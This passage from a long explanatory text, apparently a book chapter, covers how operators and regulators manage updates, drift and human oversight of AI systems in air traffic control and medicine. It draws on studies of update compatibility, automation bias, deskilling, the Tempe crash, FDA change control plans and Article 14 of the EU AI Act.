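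They define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the new one gets 950 right but gets 40 of the old version's 900 wrong. Both versions are right in 860 cases, so compatibility is 860/900, or about 95.6%.

That seems high, but it means that 40 of the new version's 50 errors are in cases where operators had no reason to expect any. Assume that operators know exactly where the old version fails, and catch 90% of errors there but only 10% elsewhere:

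| Per 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where operators expect them | 100 | 10 |
| Errors where operators trust the system | 0 | 40 |
| Errors that operators miss | 10 | 37 |

The system makes half as many errors, but operators miss nearly four times as many. The new version would match the old one only if it introduced at most ten new errors, a compatibility of about 98.9%. In practice, operators never know the old version this exactly, so the real loss would be smaller.

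Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with online workers, who played a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Workers could instead have the answer computed, which was always safe but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

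After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which made errors only on some of the objects Marvin had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made errors on new kinds of objects. The compatible update improved results, but the incompatible one made them worse than with no update.

This follows from how workers are paid. A worker who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts 80% of the labels and earns 3.2 cents a round. If all of the improved Marvin's errors fall among the labels she accepts, she earns only 0.2 cents a round until she notices the change.

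Workers in the game couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers generated the correct labels at random. But in real work, an air traffic controller can often see that a proposed climb leads into other traffic. The result therefore applies best to operators who are too busy to check or have no independent way to do so.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained models that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, increasing the training data from 200 to 5,000 examples. Every model improved, but compatibility was between 40% and 76%. Most updates are smaller than this 25-fold increase in data, so they would probably be more compatible, but the results show that better accuracy doesn't guarantee compatibility.

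Their remedy is to change what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. They minimise

*L* + λ*D*

where *D* is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of those cases costs twice as much as a mistake elsewhere. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could cost much more.

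*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this by tuning the trade-off to each user, though the gains varied widely between users. Such tuning suits a tool that one person uses alone. In a control room, it could leave two controllers on the same watch with systems that have different weaknesses, which would make their tips to each other unreliable and handovers harder.

Compatibility also isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. If a new version misses far fewer tumours but makes some unfamiliar mistakes, a hospital with ten radiologists may do better to install it and retrain them.

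### What operators need to know

Before a new version goes live, operators need to know:

- which kinds of case it now gets wrong that the old version got right;
- which of the old weaknesses have gone, so they can stop checking for them;
- whether its scope, authority, timing or reasons for deferral have changed;
- how to see which version is running, report a problem and stop it.

In the 1,000-case example, the 40 new errors are more useful to operators than the new accuracy figure. If 30 of them involve turboprops in strong headwinds, controllers can practise with those flights in a simulator, or the centre can exclude them until the next release. If nobody can find a pattern in the new errors, a briefing won't help much, which is a reason not to release the version.

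Which examples operators see also matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people, none of them chosen for expertise, corrected a software agent in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, most of them saw the old and updated agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

One group saw the agents from before and after the update replay the situation the group had just corrected. When an update made the agent worse overall, this group rejected it 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Another group saw the situation in which the two agents' scores differed most, and rejected harmful updates 72.7% of the time. Yet the first group rated its demonstrations higher for showing how feedback had changed the agent. Operators' satisfaction with a briefing is therefore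 a poor measure of whether it worked.

The grid game had a known score, so finding the most revealing situation was easy. A control centre could instead use its regression tests, choosing cases where the versions differ and experienced controllers consider one answer clearly worse. The cases should include some where the new version gives the worse answer. Replaying only the mistakes that the update fixed would show controllers something close to what the first group saw.

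A newly added task needs its own briefing. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 240 participants and 7,200 trials, in which people carried over their expectations of an AI system from unrelated earlier tasks. They also adjusted those expectations too little after seeing how well it did. If controllers react the same way, a year of successful automated speed control could make them too confident in automated descents from the first day, and a few early mistakes might not correct that.

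### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Updates are also a problem for regulators, because a review of one version may not apply to the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It lists the same three parts of a plan as the December 2024 version, which explains them in detail. The right-hand column below applies them to the wrist X-ray software from the section on choosing work, using invented numbers.

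| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example: adding a portable scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether they apply everywhere | One manual update, the same for all hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test against fixed pass marks and release the update | Miss no more than 2% of fractures in 1,000 new portable images, and do no worse on the old scanners |
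| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests control the risks | More patients can use the software, but poorer images may hide fractures |

Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same population, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the software to a particular group of patients. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. Letting the X-ray software discharge patients without a radiologist's opinion would probably change that use, so it would need a separate review.

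A manufacturer can make a change without a new submission only if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol. A manufacturer that releases retrained software despite it missing 3% of fractures has broken the plan. The device would then generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. Significant changes outside the plan and most changes to the plan itself are likely to need a new submission. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when one is needed, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

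This makes the manufacturer set its pass marks in advance. Under a related draft on plans for medical devices in general, the impact assessment should explain how one change may affect another, according to Clinical Pathways' *New Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*. The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates itself automatically, even continuously, but it suggests setting limits on such updates and discussing them with the agency early. Those limits would have to be strict, because continuous updating has the drawbacks of online learning.

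The December 2024 version recommends telling users that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The doctor in the readmission example would not have learned of the problem from overall performance figures, which improved from 95% to 98%. A manufacturer can fix this by adding a minimum compatibility for each patient group to the protocol's pass marks.

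### Monitoring after acceptance

A system's test results slowly go out of date because its surroundings change, even if nobody changes the system. This drift takes two main forms. The inputs may change, as when an airline buys a new type of aircraft, or the right answer for the same input may change, as when crews start to descend more steeply. A centre can detect new inputs quickly by comparing incoming data with the test data. Detecting a change in the right answer takes longer because somebody has to find out what the right answer was, which can take two years in breast screening.

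Goodman and colleagues point out that software can't directly measure its own accuracy on live data, so their monitor uses substitutes such as the model's confidence and how closely new images resemble the training images. They tested these on pictures of rotated digits. A model trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees identified all the digits turned by 10 to 20 degrees correctly, but only 22% of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. The substitute measures generally got worse as accuracy fell. Automatic retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made little difference when they changed quickly.

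Digits are a very easy case, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as with the portable scanner in the deferral example. The substitutes are useful as an early warning, but experienced operators still need to review a regular sample of real cases.

Organisations often watch the override rate, the share of proposals that operators reject or change. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, because it depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors operators catch, and how often they reject a sound proposal. In the table, the override rate falls by the same amount for two very different reasons:

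| Per 1,000 proposals | First year | Later, if the system improves | Later, if checking weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Unsafe proposals overridden | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound proposals overridden | 19 | 20 | 8 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe proposals accepted | 10 | 2 | 30 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell whether the system has improved or operators are checking its proposals less carefully, and might raise the system's authority in either case. To find out, experienced operators can review 200 randomly chosen accepted proposals. On average, they should find fewer than one unsafe proposal if the system has improved and about six if checking has weakened.

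Near misses, events that came close to causing harm, reveal problems earlier than accidents do because they are more common. If a centre has one near miss per 1,000 flights and one loss of separation per 100,000, then 10,000 flights produce about ten near misses and probably no losses. If the risk doubles, the same number of flights will produce about 20 near misses, which is a noticeable rise, but probably still no losses.

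People report near misses unevenly, though. A rise in reports may come from a campaign to encourage them, and a fall may mean that operators fear blame. Software can record some near misses automatically, such as two aircraft passing within 6 miles of each other, or a veto in the last five seconds of the countdown. These records give a steadier count, while operators explain in their reports what happened.

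### When to withdraw a task

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. The conditions that the centre wrote down for lowering authority should therefore cover what monitoring may find. For example:

| What happens | First response |
|---|---|
| An unsafe action reaches an aircraft | Stop the task in every sector that runs the same version |
| Incoming data go beyond the tested range | Defer the affected flights to controllers |
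| Near misses exceed the agreed rate | Return to consent and review recent cases |
| An old task gets worse after an update | Restore the previous version |
| Reviewers stop checking samples | Suspend any increase in scope or authority, and restart the reviews |
| Too few controllers can still work without the system | Reduce its use until enough have practised |

The last trigger is easy to miss because the system may be working perfectly while operators lose practice.

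Any operator on shift should be able to stop the system without first proving that it has a fault. The return to the old procedure then needs a set order:

1. The controller or supervisor stops the system from issuing new instructions.
2. The display lists every instruction already in effect, and the controller confirms or changes each one.
3. The supervisor reduces incoming traffic to what the staff can handle by hand and calls in a second controller if necessary.
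4. The centre tells neighbouring sectors and the next shift which tasks have stopped.
5. Engineers save the data and the exact version, so that they can replay what happened.
6. The people who accepted the task decide whether to restore an earlier version, narrow the scope or withdraw it permanently. Any return to use needs a new acceptance.

For operators, restoring an earlier version is another update, even if its long record makes it seem the safest choice. In the 1,000-case example, the older version is also right in 860 of the 950 cases that the newer one gets right, so going back has a compatibility of 90.5%, compared with 95.6% for the original update. Of the older version's 100 errors, 90 are in cases that the newer version gets right, where controllers may have stopped checking. Controllers therefore need a briefing before the older version returns, and the centre should use the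 manual procedure until they have had it.

Withdrawing one task can also affect others. If the centre accepted automated descents while the speed system was spacing the traffic evenly, the descent system may never have handled the less regular traffic that returns when the speed system is withdrawn. Unless the descent system has been tested on such traffic, the controller should take back the descents as well.

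## Supervising a system that is usually right

When a system that handles descents is withdrawn, the controller who takes over may not have handled a descent herself for a year. She spent that year watching the system handle them, usually well. People are poor at this kind of monitoring, and it leaves them out of practice when they have to act.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) observed that process plant designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

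An operator needs skill to take over from the system, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. She also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong when she takes over. If a reading then looks strange, she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own clumsy correction caused it.

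The operator also has no up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can act only on what she picks up in the first few moments.

Automation is also difficult for a person to check because companies install it to do the job better than a person can. If it weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

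The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because their operators intervene least often. Supervisors of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Like that first generation, most controllers and radiologists who supervise AI today have done the work without it.

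Training people to follow procedures doesn't help them with faults that no procedure covers. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the engineers who design people's work. These engineers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without that variation.

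Bainbridge draws on other people's studies and examples from industry, and reports no new experiment. The argument also combines several problems that researchers have since studied separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four ways supervision fails

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial one step a second and respond whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times every half-hour. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. They still caught most of the jumps in the second hour, so Bainbridge goes too far in citing this research for the claim that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But Mackworth's participants had a signal every two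 and a half minutes on average, and a control room may go months without one.

Complacency means checking a system too little because it has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while software dealt with engine faults. The participants had to catch the faults the software missed. For some, the software caught the same share throughout the session, either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose software performed consistently noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those whose software varied.

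When people had only the engine to watch, the difference disappeared. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from the way busy people divided their attention, whereas Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do. Watching a steady system less closely is sensible up to a point, but people in this experiment watched it too little.

Operators can also lose awareness of the situation, even if they are looking at the right display. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, those who had worked under full automation took longer than the others to make decisions by hand. They noticed the basic information about as well as the others but understood less well what it meant. Making the decisions apparently kept the other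 participants' understanding up to date.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. It can affect someone who is alert and well informed. An operator may accept a wrong proposal, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The danger depends on how much authority the system has. When the system needs the operator's consent, the operator decides on every action, so automation bias is the main concern. When the operator can veto actions or review them later, they may make no decisions for hours, and falling vigilance, complacency and lost awareness become more important.

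### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 breast scans to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings. Each scan came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestion was correct for all of the first 10 scans, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

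| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch expected wrong AI suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists, but he found it surprising that they also affected highly experienced ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced group was the most likely to follow suggestions that made a scan look worse than it was.

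The effect is large, but the table exaggerates the harm from bad advice. Radiologists received a suggestion for every scan, so the table compares their scores with correct and incorrect suggestions, and their unaided score may lie between the two. A wrong category is also less serious than a missed cancer, since it may not change what happens to the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product.

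A 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined scans without AI and then with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The test set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these without the AI, but only 39% with it.

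Their eye movements changed much less. With the AI, they fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Many readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. If so, telling them to look more carefully might not help much.

Readers were more accurate with the AI on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked, which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. They gave the correct answer 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. In one example, the marks carried scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured readers. All readers did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the scans again.

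In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms misled some readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the AI gave a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable when reading alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. Experience seems to help, but these groups are too small to show that it fully protects readers, and it did not fully protect them in Dratsch's experiment.

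Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 23 percentage points.

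Evidence from everyday care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot prepared assessments for physicians before they saw patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish these physicians' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, which suggests that they didn't copy the assessments. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women the software had flagged as extra high risk. Both trials show that clinicians don't follow AI blindly, but because neither planted errors, they don't show how well clinicians catch its mistakes.

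The overall harm from automation bias depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and readers' detection of those 100 falls from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham. Readers would then miss 32 cancers that they would have found without the software. The software would still do more good than harm if it helped them find more than 32 extra cancers among the other 900. MASAI's higher sensitivity suggests that this is possible.

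### Whether operators lose the skill

All these experiments tested people while they had AI advice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who regularly use AI become worse at working without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

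In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI software that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

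| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI partly explained them.

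The third row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. If the doctors had kept their earlier skill and AI had added 8 points, the rate on days with AI would have been about 36%. The actual rate was 25.3%, slightly lower than before anyone had used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because their unaided groups had also got worse. But something unrelated to AI could also have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

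One possible explanation for the drop is a change in patients. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of the patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were looking less carefully. The biggest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, as one would expect if that rate had been unusually high by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused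 the drop. A group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to identify the cause, but the study had none.

Even if AI was the cause, doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. It seems more plausible that they changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software's marks instead of searching, and people can reverse a habit faster than they can rebuild a skill. In a more favourable reading, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that doctors move their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. If doctors do shift their effort this way, one would expect better results on AI days than before AI, but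 the Polish adenoma figures don't show that. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% in the last phase. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

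The Norwegian results are fairly strong evidence against a drop as large as the Polish one. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds. In Norway, the 95% confidence intervals for the corresponding ratio were 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones, both above 0.69. But the Norwegian study used different software and a different measure, and its doctors worked without AI for months at the end, which would have given them time to recover from a temporary dip. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in those final months. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's result reassuring.

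Colonoscopy may also be a mild test of skill loss, because doctors using AI still steer the camera and look at every image, so they keep practicing much of the skill. A controller whose system handles all descents gets no practice at them. None of these studies covers operators who learned the job with AI from the start, and Bainbridge was most worried about that generation.

### How long a takeover takes

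An operator who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do, and act. The takeover works only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>available</sub>

Each mechanism affects a different part of this sum. Poor vigilance and complacency delay the operator in noticing a problem, and lost awareness slows their understanding of it. A lack of practice can slow the decision and the action. Automation bias may prevent the takeover, because the operator never concludes that anything is wrong.

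In the head-on conflict from the first section, two aircraft will be 5 miles apart in 180 seconds. Suppose the system should have separated them but fails without an alarm. The table gives invented but plausible times for a controller who has been working the traffic by hand and one who has only been watching.

| Step | Working by hand | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
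| Understand the traffic around it | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Choose a safe instruction | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Give it, get a response and let the aircraft climb 1,000 feet | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Total | 140 seconds | 200 seconds |

The controller who has been working by hand finishes with 40 seconds to spare, while the one who has been watching is 20 seconds late. In the second case, the climbing aircraft has gained only about 670 feet of the 1,000 it needs when the two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other. They pass about 19 seconds later, almost 1,000 feet apart, so they lose separation but don't collide.

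A longer delay is much more dangerous. If the second controller takes a minute to notice instead of 20 seconds, the climb starts just as the aircraft come within 5 miles, and they pass about 310 feet apart.

The margin is small because 90 seconds of the total depend on the pilot and the aircraft, and better controller training can't shorten them. The centre can gain more by having the system raise an alarm earlier or by keeping aircraft further apart. Testers should also measure takeover times with controllers who have been watching for an hour, since those who have just sat down will probably be faster.

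### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified a dangerous situation 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, so the operator got an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car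 hit Herzberg. She braked after the collision.

Nobody can notice, understand, decide and act in 0.2 seconds, so the alert was useless. The arrangement could work only if the operator watched the road throughout the journey as closely as if she were driving. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They gave her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. Managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did.

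Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The crash shows what can happen when a company makes a person's attention its last protection and then does little to support or check it. It doesn't show how often ordinary supervisors fail, because watching television at work is a worse lapse than one would expect in a control room.

### How well the countermeasures work

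Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, where that is impossible, practise in a simulator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found some support for this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Returning an automated task to people for ten minutes made them better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. But doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of the later examinations without AI, so if AI did make them worse, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it.

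Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Control centres should therefore give controllers whole traffic situations to plan, because issuing a few clearances by hand would exercise only the easier part of the skill. For faults that nobody can predict, Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and practising with rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't.

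There is only weak evidence that asking operators to form their own judgement before they see an AI's advice reduces automation bias. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant. But clinicians did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, when the AI went first.

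Judging first could still protect people when the AI's advice is wrong, and this trial doesn't rule that out. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so being influenced by it mostly helped. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

When clinicians went first, the system received their answers, and its supposedly independent list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the system went first. A second opinion is less useful if the system has seen the first, so designers should withhold the operator's answer until the system has produced its own. Cues about the advice may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised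 trial in which accuracy ratings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

Inserting test cases makes errors less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss rare things. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Airport security already uses test cases. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon wasn't real.

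Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. Telling operators about each planted error straight afterwards should reduce that risk, since they can then separate the tests from the system's real mistakes. Test cases also measure how many errors operators catch. If a hospital plants 100 errors over ten weeks and radiologists catch 80, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Planting errors works well with scans, because the hospital can withdraw the test before anyone contacts a patient. An air traffic control centre would have to run the tests in a simulator, because a controller who saw a false conflict on a live radar screen might turn a real aircraft to resolve it.

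Limiting the length of a watch addresses only falling vigilance. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their performance. But Bainbridge observed that operators need 15 to 30 minutes to form a picture of the process, so an operator who prepares for 15 minutes and then watches for 30 spends a third of the 45 minutes preparing. Shorter watches also mean more handovers, and information can get lost in each one. Half-hour watches therefore suit work such as screening X-rays, where each case stands alone, better than work where the operator has to follow a developing situation.

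The remaining option is to share the work so that the operator always has some to do. Path B does this by giving the system complete flights instead of asking people to monitor it. Sharing the work keeps skills in use and avoids the boredom of pure monitoring. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who kept some part in the decisions also stayed more aware of the situation than those under full automation.

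But an operator who is busy with her own flights is likely to check the system's flights less. In the 1993 experiment, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks, and in the Delft simulation, all six controllers said they paid less attention to the machine's aircraft. Sharing the work is therefore a good way to keep operators capable, but not to make them catch the system's errors. It makes most sense where another safeguard, such as an independent conflict alarm, covers the system's share.

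### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of many of these systems. Under Article 14, providers must design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

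These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, and the second is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Air traffic control isn't on the Act's list, but the EU must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes aviation rules for AI, so they will reach controllers indirectly.

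Article 14 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Required ability | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Realistic for stable weaknesses that operators meet often, but doubtful for rare failures |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Easy to teach, but the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice |
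| Interpret the output correctly | Possible if operators have information of their own to compare it with |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Possible only if a takeover fits into the time available |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Realistic for a cooling plant, but much harder for aircraft in flight |

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. The article also doesn't specify how many errors people must catch. A company could install a stop button, run a training course and claim to comply, even if its operators missed most failures.

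Regulators could prevent this by insisting on evidence that operators can oversee the system "effectively". A provider could show how many planted errors operators catch in normal working conditions, and how quickly they take over after an hour of watching. For a system like the one in the 180-second example, the second measurement would show that the controller can't oversee it effectively, however well trained she is. The provider would then have to add an earlier alarm or an automatic fallback, or restrict the system to traffic that leaves the controller enough time to take over.

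## Measuring whether trust matches performance

Operators need to reject the system's wrong outputs and accept its right ones, which they can do only if their trust matches its performance. A test with planted errors shows how many mistakes operators catch, but an operator who rejected every output would catch them all and make the system useless.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Most of the vocabulary for describing calibration, the match between trust and performance, comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls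 short of the system's capability, and it can lead to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

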